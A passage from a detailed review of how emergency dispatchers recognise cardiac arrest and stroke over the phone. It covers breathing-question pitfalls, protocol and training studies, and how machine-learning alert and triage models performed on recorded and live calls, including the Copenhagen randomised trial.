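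Fifty of the 113 callers qualified their answer about the patient's breathing, for example with "yes but she's battling" or "yes he's snoring". The protocol used in Perth, the MPDS, lists several such descriptions as signs of ineffective breathing. But dispatchers recorded the patient as breathing after 47 of the 50 qualified answers (94%), the same share as after a plain yes. They later recognised 36% of the arrests where the caller gave a qualified yes and 22% of those with a plain yes, a difference that could be due to chance.

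Riou and colleagues think conversational habits explain part of this. People prefer to agree with each other, and in an earlier study, English speakers confirmed 72% of the yes-or-no questions they answered. A worried caller is therefore likely to say yes first and then describe what is wrong. The dispatcher, who must record one of four options on the screen, may stop listening after the yes. The exchange about breathing lasted a median of four seconds in missed arrests and seven in recognised ones.

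These delays affect the patients who have the most to gain. *Description of Abnormal Breathing Is Associated With Improved Outcomes* (Fukushima, Panczyk and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,411 arrests in Arizona. Callers described abnormal breathing in 459 of them, and 19.6% of those patients survived, compared with 8.8% of the others. After adjustment for differences such as age, heart rhythm and whether anyone saw the collapse, their odds of survival were still 63% higher. Yet dispatchers recognised 80% of these patients' arrests, against 93% of the others, and took 45 seconds longer to do so.

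Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, sorted callers' words into 23 categories in 375 Western Australian calls that dispatchers had already treated as arrests. Overall, 85% of the patients were in arrest, including 43 of the 56 whose caller was unsure about breathing, 7 of the 11 described as gasping, and 22 of the 32 whose caller had at some point said the patient was breathing. Many of those 32 callers had also said the patient was not breathing, or had added a worrying detail.

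The odds of cardiac arrest are lower among unconscious patients in general. Fukushima, Imanishi and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, recorded callers' descriptions of unresponsive patients in Nara, Japan. Of the 57 patients whose callers said they were not breathing, 40 were in arrest, compared with 17 of 43 when the caller was unsure and 4 of 58 when the caller reported normal breathing. The researchers excluded unwitnessed arrests, so the true shares are probably higher.

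### Other reasons for missing an arrest

A caller who is not beside the patient cannot answer either question well. Blomberg and colleagues' trial included 654 confirmed arrests, and in 66 of them the caller was not with the patient. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues note that 16 studies published since 2014 excluded such callers, and that no study has examined them specifically. Published rates therefore probably overstate how often dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest.

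Some patients shake when their heart stops, and the caller reports a seizure. This happens in 4% to 12% of arrest calls, according to Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, but only 2% of the calls that describe a seizure are arrests. Because a dispatcher who assumes an ordinary seizure will usually be right, these arrests are easy to miss. Like patients who gasp, these patients are more likely to survive than other arrest patients.

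According to the review, callers delay recognition when they offer a diagnosis instead of describing what they see, especially if the diagnosis is wrong. Dispatchers also delay it when they follow up the diagnosis before asking about consciousness. Callers who say that the patient is dead make the arrest easier to recognise, but they refuse more often to do CPR. Dispatchers tend to ask fewer questions when the caller is a health professional. One Danish study linked such callers to missed arrests, while a Finnish one found no difference.

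Caller distress is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. In a Taiwanese study of 367 arrests, researchers rated only 8.4% of callers as too upset to cooperate, meaning they were crying or yelling. Calming them took time, but those the dispatcher reassured then started compressions quickly. Other studies, however, found that upset callers delayed recognition of the arrest. Language barriers also delay it.

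Dispatchers also get little practice. In Finland, those who had handled more than four arrests in a six-year study period recognised them more often.

### How many arrests dispatchers recognise, and how fast

*Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020), a review commissioned by ILCOR, gives the most thorough count, covering 46 studies and 84,534 arrests. In the median study, dispatchers recognized 79% of arrests. The middle half of the studies fell between 69% and 83%, and the full range was 46% to 98%. In the one study of children, dispatchers recognized 71% of arrests, and only 4% of the children they suspected of being in arrest actually were.

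The reviewers did not pool the results, because 18 of their 47 studies had a high risk of bias and the studies measured recognition differently. Some counted an arrest as recognised only if the dispatcher offered CPR instructions. Specificity ranged from 32% to 100%, and it depends even more on which calls a study includes. Most emergency calls are obviously not arrests, so a study that includes them all will report a specificity near 100%. Specificity will usually be lower in a study restricted to unconscious patients, because it tests only the difficult decisions.

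| Study | Calls included | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg and colleagues, Copenhagen | All emergency calls | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, England | Calls with any code that an arrest had received | 72.8% | 99.4% |
| Orpet and colleagues, King County | Unconscious patients | 90% | 70% |
| Fukushima and colleagues, Nara | Unresponsive patients, revised protocol | 93% | 50% |

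The English figure covers only patients taken to hospital. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* found that in 30% of those arrests, the caller said the patient was breathing or breathing effectively.

Recognition usually takes one to two minutes, and compressions start a minute or more later.

| Service | Time to recognition | Time to first compression |
|---|---|---|
| King County, median | 52 seconds | 148 seconds |
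| Arizona, no abnormal breathing described | 74 seconds | 198 seconds |
| Arizona, abnormal breathing described | 119 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Copenhagen, mean | 102 seconds | 149 seconds to the start of instructions |

The Copenhagen times include about 15 seconds at the start of the call, when the police are still on the line. The times come from the trial's control group, which contained only arrests that a model had also detected, so these arrests may have been easier to recognise than average. For King County, Orpet and colleagues give 72 seconds in their abstract but 52 seconds in their results. The 52 seconds fits the other steps, which were 38 seconds to establish unconsciousness and 14 more for the breathing question. In a Swedish study that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe, dispatchers recognised only a quarter of 851 arrests within the first minute.

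### Do different questions work better?

No randomised trial has compared one dispatch protocol with another. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found 26 studies of protocols and quality improvement, all observational, and 20 reported only the share of arrests recognised. That is a serious weakness, because a service can recognise more arrests by suspecting arrest more often.

The choice between the two main types of protocol seems to matter little. In the one direct comparison that Drennan and colleagues found, recognition was 82% with the MPDS in Richmond, Virginia, and 77% with criteria-based dispatch in Oslo, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinical training did not make an obvious difference either. Sweden and Denmark had similar recognition rates, although all the Danish dispatchers had a medical background and 53% of the Swedish ones did not.

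Changes to the breathing question, and training in how to use it, have had clearer effects.

| Change | Design | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of breathing descriptions that should prompt CPR, Nara | Before and after, 140 arrests | 59% given CPR instructions | 78% |
| Extra questions about agonal breathing, Dallas | Before and after, 962 arrests | 72% recognised | 81% |
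| Strict use of the existing protocol, with training and on-screen reminders, Denmark | Before and after, 417 arrests | 82% recognised | 93% |
| New protocol with training and quality control, Taiwan | Before and after, 1,426 arrests | 55% recognised | 69% |
| Training with simulation and feedback | Before and after | 89% recognised | 95% |
| Simulation training | Randomised, 157 dispatchers | 53% of harder cases recognised | 68% |

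In Dallas, dispatchers asked the caller to count the patient's breaths aloud and hold the phone near the patient's mouth. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that missed arrests fell from 28% to 18.8%. In the simulation and feedback study, dispatchers misinterpreted agonal breathing in 25% of cases before the training and 10% after it.

Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of other changes at the same time. Fukushima and colleagues could not tell what had helped in Nara and suggest that the list may have reminded dispatchers to consider an arrest. Dispatchers using the list also gave unnecessary CPR instructions for 45 of 143 unresponsive patients who were not in arrest. The randomised trial is stronger evidence, but it tested training rather than a script.

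French and Singaporean services ask the caller to put a hand on the patient's abdomen and feel for breathing. In studies of this method, recognition of cardiac arrest varied too widely, from 61% to 93%, to show an advantage.

Dropping the breathing question would avoid the problem of gasping. Orpet and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers in King County had started CPR instructions for every unconscious patient, they would have caught the 14 arrests they missed and saved about 14 seconds per call. But they would have offered instructions for 544 patients who were not in arrest, instead of 164. The researchers concluded that this might not be a good trade.

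Simpler scripts may still save time. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a simulation with university students, callers given a simplified protocol recognised the arrest in a median of 52 seconds, compared with 74 for the standard one. They also started compressions sooner (188 seconds against 260), but that difference could be due to chance. English services now ask a few extra questions at the very start of the call to find arrests sooner, but *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* found that these often caused misunderstandings between caller and dispatcher.

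### What a missed or late recognition costs

If the dispatcher misses the arrest, the patient may get no compressions until the crew arrives. Drennan and colleagues cite research in which patients who received CPR from a bystander were three times as likely to survive. In the Arizona data the benefit was smaller, with bystander CPR raising the odds of survival by 57% after adjustment (plausible range 15% to 114%). This may be partly because Fukushima and colleagues adjusted for whether the heart was in a rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. Compressions may help to preserve that rhythm, so adjusting for it could hide some of their effect.

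Telephone instructions can double the share of patients who get bystander CPR, according to research that Fukushima and colleagues cite. They also estimate that survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR. By that estimate, the 45-second delay in Arizona would reduce survival by 5% to 8%. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a scoping review, cites a study in which each 30-second delay in detecting the arrest was associated with a 3% drop in good neurological recovery.

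All of these estimates are observational, since no service could ethically withhold CPR instructions from half its callers. Viereck, Møller and colleagues (2016) state in *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* that recognition can triple survival. However, a simple comparison of recognised and missed arrests can overstate or understate the benefit. Dispatchers easily recognise arrests in patients whom callers describe as dead, who rarely survive, and more often miss them in patients who are gasping, who survive more often. Both patterns make the benefit look smaller than it is. Calls from people who are not with the patient make it look larger, because the dispatcher is more likely to miss the arrest and there may be nobody there to do compressions.

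Recognising an arrest also doesn't guarantee that the patient receives CPR. In Copenhagen's control group, dispatchers recognised 304 of 336 arrests but started CPR instructions in 208. In King County, they recognised 121 arrests and 95 patients received compressions. Some callers cannot move the patient onto the floor, and others refuse.

The dispatcher's wording may help persuade callers to do CPR. *'We're going to do CPR'* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) analysed 424 calls in which the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. Callers agreed to do CPR in 43% of cases when the dispatcher asked whether they wanted to, 84% when the dispatcher said they needed to, and 97% when the dispatcher said "we are going to do CPR". Dispatchers may have asked more tentatively when a caller already sounded reluctant, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap, but it is easy to change. Persistence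 also worked, since 25 of the 66 callers who first declined later agreed.

The dispatcher's instructions matter too. Rescue breaths can delay compressions, and Lapostolle and colleagues describe a randomised study in which instructions that included rescue breaths did not improve survival and led fewer bystanders to start compressions.

Starting CPR on someone who does not need it is usually much less dangerous than missing an arrest. Bystanders gave compressions to 85 patients in King County and 14 in Nara who were not in arrest. Hospital doctors did not report any harm to the Nara patients, and earlier studies recorded mainly chest discomfort and minor rib fractures. Orpet and colleagues warn that even rare serious injuries would add up if services everywhere adopted a much looser rule.

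ILCOR accepts some false alarms for this reason. In *Dispatch Diagnosis of Cardiac Arrest (BLS)* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2019), it recommends that every dispatch centre use a standard algorithm or set of criteria, track how well it recognises arrests and try to miss as few as possible. ILCOR calls this a strong recommendation but rates the evidence as very low in certainty, and it does not recommend any particular protocol.

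## Do machine-learning models recognise emergencies better than dispatchers?

On recordings of past calls, machine-learning models have usually recognised more emergencies than the dispatchers who took the calls. Models for cardiac arrest also recognise it sooner, but they raise more false alarms. Models that rank all patients by risk were more accurate than dispatchers' priorities in most comparisons, partly because researchers judged both on outcomes that dispatchers were not trying to predict. Nearly all of this evidence comes from old records at a single service.

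### How a model gets from speech to an alert

The most studied model is one that the Danish company Corti built for emergency calls in Copenhagen. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*. Speech recognition software transcribes the call, and a classifier estimates from the unedited transcript how likely it is that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The classifier learned from recordings that the researchers had labelled as arrests or other calls.

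In live use, the model recalculates the estimate every second from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far, according to the later trial by Blomberg and colleagues. Ten seconds into a call, the text may contain little more than an address, so the estimate stays low. It may jump when a caller says her husband has collapsed and is making odd noises. Once the estimate passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

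The Copenhagen model gives no reason for its alerts. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses it as her example of a black box because dispatchers cannot tell whether a particular alert is right. She also notes that it has limits with callers who have an accent, speak a dialect or do not speak Danish.

Researchers from Corti and the Copenhagen service later built a similar model for strokes, which *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail. The speech recognition software was trained on 173 hours of hand-transcribed emergency calls. The classifier receives a list of the words and word fragments that occur in the transcript, and five small neural networks each turn that list into a score. The researchers also tried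 larger networks that take account of word order, including a Danish language model, but these did no better. They suspect that the data contained too few strokes for a complex model to learn from.

Speech recognition makes many mistakes on emergency calls. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes one project in which the best of three systems made 42 errors per 100 words. On simulated French calls, a system tuned to such calls made 16 errors per 100 words, compared with 36 for Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose system. These error rates can mislead because they count every word equally. Wenstrup and colleagues point out that a system that drops every "uh" will have a high error rate without losing any meaning, while one that fails only on rare words such as "thrombolysis" may miss a stroke.

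### The 2019 test on recorded calls

Blomberg and colleagues ran the cardiac arrest model on recordings of 108,607 calls that Copenhagen dispatchers had handled in 2014. Of these, 918 were about a cardiac arrest. The researchers left out arrests that the ambulance crew witnessed and those in which someone had started CPR before calling, because the dispatcher had nothing left to recognise. They tested the model only on calls it had not been trained on.

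The table compares the model with the dispatchers who took the calls. It also gives the model's results on 169,049 live calls in 2018 and 2019.

| | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2018–19 | Model, live calls 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

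The model was also faster on the recordings, recognising cardiac arrest in a median of 44 seconds, against 54 for dispatchers. In the 655 arrests that both recognised, it was 26 seconds faster on average, because its lead was larger in the calls where dispatchers took longest.

The model's overall sensitivity does not show how much it could add to a dispatcher's own judgement, because it combines arrests that dispatchers recognised with those they missed. The model flagged 655 of the 665 arrests that dispatchers recognised but only 117 of the 253 they missed (46%), leaving 136 that neither recognised.

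Many of the patients in the 117 extra arrests had a relatively good chance of survival. Someone had seen the collapse in 61% of these arrests, compared with 49% of those that dispatchers recognised. Gasping may explain why dispatchers missed so many witnessed arrests. But in about a third of the 117 calls, the caller was not beside the patient. Some would have had to leave the phone to start compressions, and others could not reach the patient.

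The test probably overstated the model's accuracy, because the model classified each call at the end of the recording, when the text could include the dispatcher's own instructions to start CPR. This may partly explain why it flagged nearly all the arrests that dispatchers had recognised. It cannot explain why the model also flagged 117 arrests that dispatchers missed, or why it recognised arrests faster.

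### Why four in five alerts were false

A positive predictive value of 20.9% means that only about one alert in five was for a real cardiac arrest. The value is low despite a specificity of 97.3% because arrests are rare, at 0.845% of calls. It depends only on that share, the sensitivity and the specificity.

Of every 10,000 calls, about 85 are cardiac arrests. The model flags 84.1% of these, or 71. It also wrongly flags 2.7% of the other 9,915 calls, or 268.

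| | Cardiac arrest | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 71 | 268 | 339 |
| No alert | 14 | 9,647 | 9,661 |
| Total | 85 | 9,915 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 71 out of 339, or 21%. As a formula, with *p* for the share of calls that are arrests:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Because other calls outnumber cardiac arrests by more than 100 to one, a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are arrests. Catching every arrest at the same specificity would barely help, since only 24% of alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 99.3%.

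The model's positive predictive value fell to 17.8% in live use because arrests made up only 0.66% of the live calls, even though its sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher than before. At the 2014 rate, the same formula gives about 22% for the live model. A service that copies a model from elsewhere should therefore expect a different share of false alerts, even if the model works equally well there.

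The published rates imply that the model raised about 2,900 false alarms in 2014, or eight a day, while dispatchers raised about 1,350. The model found 107 more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, with about 15 extra false alarms for each additional arrest.

Most false alerts would not have led to an extra ambulance, however. During the live trial, the model raised 4,283 false alerts, but dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to 2,764 of those patients. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on the other 1,519 would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and siren by 2.7%.

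### What later cardiac arrest studies added

The model behind the 2019 result has since handled live calls. Its accuracy held up, which does not always happen when a model is used on new data. But because of downtime, it processed only 75% of the calls that Copenhagen received during the trial, a problem that does not arise in tests on stored recordings.

In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) re-examined the live calls to see where the model failed. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers. Largely the same problems mislead dispatchers. If a caller says that a gasping patient is breathing normally, a model that has only the words of the call cannot detect the mistake unless something else in the conversation indicates an arrest.

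*Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024) found a smaller gain in the number of cardiac arrests recognised. A model trained on Swedish calls recognised 86% of 851 arrests, against 84% for dispatchers. The larger gain was in speed. The model recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute and dispatchers 25%, and the median recognition times were 72 and 94 seconds. A model may therefore add less where dispatchers already recognise most arrests, though it could still save time.

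The Swedish researchers also ran the model at several false-alarm rates. As Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh explain in *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021), a service can adjust the threshold at which the model flags a suspected cardiac arrest. With a lower threshold, the model flags more arrests, and flags them earlier because it needs less evidence, but it also produces more false alerts.

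The model's sensitivity in the Copenhagen comparison depends on its threshold for flagging a call. In the 2014 calls, the model wrongly flagged 2.7% of those that were not cardiac arrests, more than twice the dispatchers' 1.2%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a looser threshold rather than better recognition of arrests. A fairer test would compare the model and the dispatchers at the same false-alarm rate.

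### Strokes on the Copenhagen helpline

The stroke study comes closer to that fairer test because Wenstrup and colleagues set the threshold so that the model's balance between missed strokes and false alarms would resemble the dispatchers'. They trained the model on about 1.5 million helpline and emergency calls made up to 2020. They then tested it on 344,030 calls made in 2021 to Copenhagen's medical helpline, 1813, which is for problems that are not life-threatening but cannot wait for a general practitioner. Of these calls, 757 concerned a stroke.

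The model recognised 63.0% of the strokes, against 52.7% for dispatchers, and 24.9% of the calls it flagged were strokes, against 17.1% of those dispatchers flagged. It found about 80 more strokes and raised about 500 fewer false alarms. The researchers calculated that a lower threshold could let it recognise around 73% of strokes while keeping the share of its flagged calls that were false alarms no higher than the dispatchers'. It also did better than dispatchers for both men and women and for patients above and below 65, though it recognised a smaller share of strokes in younger patients (54%) than in older ones (66%).

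The result is strong, but the helpline was a favourable setting for the model. Strokes made up about one in 450 of the test calls, so dispatchers there rarely deal with one. *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching* (Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers on Copenhagen's emergency line detect 66.2% of strokes, which leaves a model less room to improve on them.

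The main comparison also left out 679 strokes, nearly half of the 2021 total. The researchers could judge the dispatcher only if a diagnostic category had been recorded, so they excluded the 231,009 calls from that year that had none. The model recognised only 48.3% of the strokes in those calls. The dispatchers' recognition rate for them is unknown, so the model may still have been better, but its 63.0% rate in the main comparison does not apply to the helpline as a whole.

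To find which words most affected the model's score, the researchers removed one word at a time from the transcripts and measured the change. Many of the most influential words described symptoms, such as "double vision", "numb" and "slurred speech", or the side of the body, but the most influential was "ambulance". Dispatchers on this line rarely send one, so the word often means that the dispatcher has already recognised something serious. In those calls, the score partly reflected the dispatcher's own judgement, which would be of no use as an alert.

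### Models that predict risk across many conditions

A model that detects one condition can help only the few patients who have it. Other researchers have tried to predict how ill any patient is, usually from the data dispatchers enter rather than from the call audio.

Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, studied 38,203 patients taken by ambulance to an emergency department in the Swedish region of Uppsala. Their models predicted hospital admission, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and death within two days. The inputs were the patient's age and sex, details such as the time of the call and the distance to hospital, and the answers nurses had recorded in the rule-based dispatch system. The researchers trained the models on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on data from 2018.

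On the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the outcome, and the nurses' priorities scored between 0.51 and 0.66. The nurses had only four priority levels, which lowers their score because many patients tie. Even so, the models extracted more information from the same answers than the existing rules and the nurses did.

Singapore had 84 ambulances for more than 190,000 calls a year, and Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023) wanted to send fewer ambulances urgently to people who could wait. In *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, they used 361,506 cases to build a model that predicts which of three urgency levels paramedics would choose after examining the patient. The model used the patient's age, sex and chief complaint, and the answers to the protocol's questions. They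 compared its predictions with the level the dispatcher had chosen, usually within a minute.

On cases not used for training, the best model over-triaged 31.1% of all patients and under-triaged 8.1%, compared with 45.7% and 6.7% for dispatchers. Wang and colleagues describe the under-triage rates as similar. They had tuned the model to match the dispatchers' under-triage rate, which it did on the training data but not on new cases. For every 1,000 cases, the model would have given 146 fewer patients an unnecessarily high priority and 14 more patients one that was too low. Whether that is an improvement depends on how ill those 14 patients were, which cannot be determined from the overall rates.

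The Singapore protocol also over-triages on purpose, automatically giving top priority to anyone with chest pain, abnormal breathing, reduced consciousness or heavy bleeding. Chest pain contributed little to the model's predictions, probably because paramedics find many patients with chest pain stable. A model trained on paramedics' findings may therefore lower the priority of patients whom the protocol treats as at risk.

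*Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage* (Inokuchi, Iwagami and colleagues, 2022) describes a Japanese model designed to identify nurses' triage mistakes rather than replace their decisions. The study used records from a private company that sends doctors to people's homes at night and on holidays. Nurses had judged over the phone that these patients needed to see a doctor within one or six hours, but in 298 cases the visiting doctor decided that the patient needed an ambulance. The model was designed to identify those cases from age, sex, complaint, existing illnesses and the nurse's triage level.

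The best version of the model had an area under the curve of 0.81 and identified 72% of the under-triaged patients. But under-triage affected fewer than one patient in 50, so only 4.9% of the patients the model flagged had been under-triaged, and someone would have had to recheck nearly a quarter of all patients. The study had no human comparison, because the nurses had by definition missed all 298 under-triaged patients. A second nurse reviewing the same notes might have done as well as the model or better. The patients were also unlike most ambulance patients. Their average age was 38, and nearly half had cold symptoms.

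The newest of these studies, *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether dispatchers' free-text notes contain information that the tick-boxes miss. It used 38,523 records of patients in Nanning, Guangxi, China, with symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. The model predicted whether the patient would die at the scene, stay dangerously unstable despite treatment, or get rapidly worse. Its only input from the notes was whether each of the 300 most common pairs of Chinese characters was present.

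On records from 2025, a model using only structured information had an area under the curve of 0.681. A model using the notes reached 0.803, and adding age, sex and the time of the call raised this only to 0.808. The tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 32% of critical outcomes. The notes clearly improved prediction, but Li and colleagues did not compare the model with the dispatchers' own priorities, so the result does not show that it would have prioritised calls better than they did.

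The Nanning study also shows how a model can become outdated. Critical outcomes fell from 35.3% of patients in the training years to 24.2% in 2025. The researchers call the model's calibration, or how well its predicted risks match actual outcomes, acceptable. They base this on a Brier score of 0.188, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. Predicting a 24.2% risk for every patient would have scored 0.183, although nobody could have known that rate in advance, and predicting 35.3% would have scored 0.196. Still, the model ranked patients much better than it estimated their risk. That is enough for choosing between two waiting patients, but not for a rule such as sending a doctor whenever the risk exceeds 20%.

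### Most models have never left the laboratory

Two reviews from 2026 show that these studies are typical. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026. Eleven built a model from past records and tested it only on other records from the same source. None of the 11 checked calibration, and the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias. Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials. Two studies used large language models as the main model, and both relied on simulated calls or written scenarios.

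One model in the review was less accurate than the dispatchers, at 75.0% against 76.8%. Others did far better than existing practice, including one that predicted which traffic crashes needed an ambulance with lights and siren. The reviewers warn against comparing these results because the studies measured different things.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is another retrospective study, an exploratory test of an AI model on recorded Norwegian calls.

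*Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) covers 236 publications from 2013 to 2024, on topics ranging from forecasting demand to reading heart rhythms in the ambulance. Of these, 32 concerned dispatch, and many of those were about where to station ambulances and which one to send rather than recognising emergencies. Across all 236 publications, fewer than 15% reported a working deployment and fewer than 5% reported sustained use with an evaluation. The shares for dispatch alone could be higher or lower.

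Testing on a single service's records is a particular weakness here because dispatch varies so much between services. A model trained on Danish nurses' conversations has learned their language, questions and habits. Even within one service, it matters how researchers divide the data. The Uppsala and Nanning researchers tested their models on a later year, which imitates real use. The Singapore and Japanese researchers divided their records at random, so the test cases came from the same months as the training cases and could not show whether changes over time would make the models less accurate.

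### What recorded calls cannot show

A model needs a label for every past case, and the label is often a substitute for urgency. In the Uppsala study, admission to a hospital ward was a poor substitute, because between 49% and 52% of patients were admitted at each of the four priority levels, from suspected cardiac arrest down to calls that could wait. The share who needed critical care or died in hospital did vary, falling from 15.7% at the top level to 4.4% at the lowest.

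The nurses' priorities were useless for predicting hospital admission, which probably explains their score of 0.51. But admission is a poor measure of how quickly a patient needs an ambulance. An elderly woman with a broken hip will need a hospital bed but can usually wait a while for the ambulance. A young man with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home the same day. A model that predicts admission well would tend to rank her above him.

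Spangler and colleagues knew this, so they averaged the predictions for their three outcomes, arguing that the same distortion was unlikely to affect them all. In the model for their later trial, which ranked waiting patients, they gave admission or death only an eighth of the weight.

Outcomes also depend on the response the patient got. If dispatchers reliably send a fast ambulance to people with a certain symptom and the crew saves them, the records will show few deaths among those people. A model trained on those records may rate the symptom as low-risk, and a service that followed the model would stop sending the fast ambulances that kept those patients alive. Researchers cannot detect this error from the records alone, because the records do not show what would have happened with a slower ambulance.

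Missing records are another problem. The Uppsala researchers excluded 44% of their records, including those of patients the crew treated and left at home. Those are the people a service would most like to identify over the phone. The stroke researchers could match only 2.4 million of 5.1 million contacts to a recording. They saw no obvious pattern in the unmatched contacts, but could not rule one out.

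Tests on recorded calls also can't show how alerts would change the conversation, because the dispatcher chose the questions without any alert on the screen. Wenstrup and colleagues stress that their model depends entirely on that conversation and on the dispatcher's skill. If dispatchers start to rely on the model and ask fewer questions, its input will get worse. However, an alert that prompts them to ask again about breathing could lead to a correct decision even if the alert itself was weak.

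Above all, a recording cannot show whether the dispatcher would have acted on the alert. Counting the 117 extra cardiac arrests from 2014 as potential gains assumes that dispatchers who had not suspected an arrest would have changed their minds because of an alert, knowing that four in five alerts were wrong. In Blomberg and colleagues' randomised trial, showing the alerts did not significantly increase the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised.

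## Do dispatchers decide better when they see a model's output?

Two randomised trials have tested this, with different results. In Copenhagen, a model's alerts about suspected cardiac arrest did not significantly increase the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised, and did not speed up recognition. In Sweden, dispatchers who could see which waiting patient a model rated at highest risk sent the next ambulance to the sickest patient somewhat more often, but the result barely reached statistical significance. Neither trial showed an effect on survival.

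### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues tested their cardiac arrest model on live emergency calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were 70% nurses and 30% paramedics. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, describes how the team prepared the dispatchers; two of the trial's investigators co-wrote it. The lead researcher gave an hour of training at each of four staff meetings. For a month before the trial, the system displayed every alert so that most dispatchers would see one, and the lead researcher stayed at the centre to answer questions.

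The trial included only calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest, and the software randomly assigned each one to an alert group or a control group. In the alert group, the words "Suspect cardiac arrest" appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it. Dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They could then ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a car with a doctor.

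The software randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers excluded 4,283 for which the national registry showed no cardiac arrest, along with some others, such as repeat calls and calls in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Reviewers listened to the recordings without knowing each call's group and judged whether and when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest.

| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden | P value |
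|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds | .90 |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds | .82 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below .05, and none of these was close to that.

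One passage in the paper assigns the counts of 296 and 304 to the wrong groups, and the table lists 296 of 318 as 93.7% instead of 93.1%. Recalculating from the counts gives a P value for recognition of about .23 instead of .15, which does not change the conclusion.

The researchers also registered the trial long after it began. They give the date as August 2019, while trials.co's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (2019), a copy of the registry entry, shows December 2019. Late registration makes it harder to check that researchers chose their main outcome in advance, but this matters less when the result is null, because a team trying to make its system look good would have chosen a different outcome.

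### How much could the alerts have helped?

Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all 1,110 arrests among the calls the model processed, but 90.5% of those in the control group, where they saw no alert. The control group's rate was higher because the group included only arrests that the model had flagged. The model and the dispatcher rely on the same conversation, so an arrest clear enough for the model to flag is usually clear enough for the dispatcher to recognise. Many of the hardest arrests never entered the trial because the model missed them. Zicari and colleagues report that the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, although the model missed fewer.

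Perfect use of the alerts could therefore have raised recognition of cardiac arrest by only 9.5 percentage points, from 90.5% to 100%. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model's and dispatchers' recognition rates on the 2014 recordings. Dispatchers had recognised 85% of the arrests that the model flagged in those recordings, so a trial restricted to flagged arrests was likely to start from a high baseline.

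The high baseline only partly explains the null result. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have missed no arrests in the alert group, compared with 32 in the control group, and the trial would have shown a clear benefit. But it could easily have missed a partial benefit. If the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise a third of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in three. If they had recognised half, the chance would have been about two in three.

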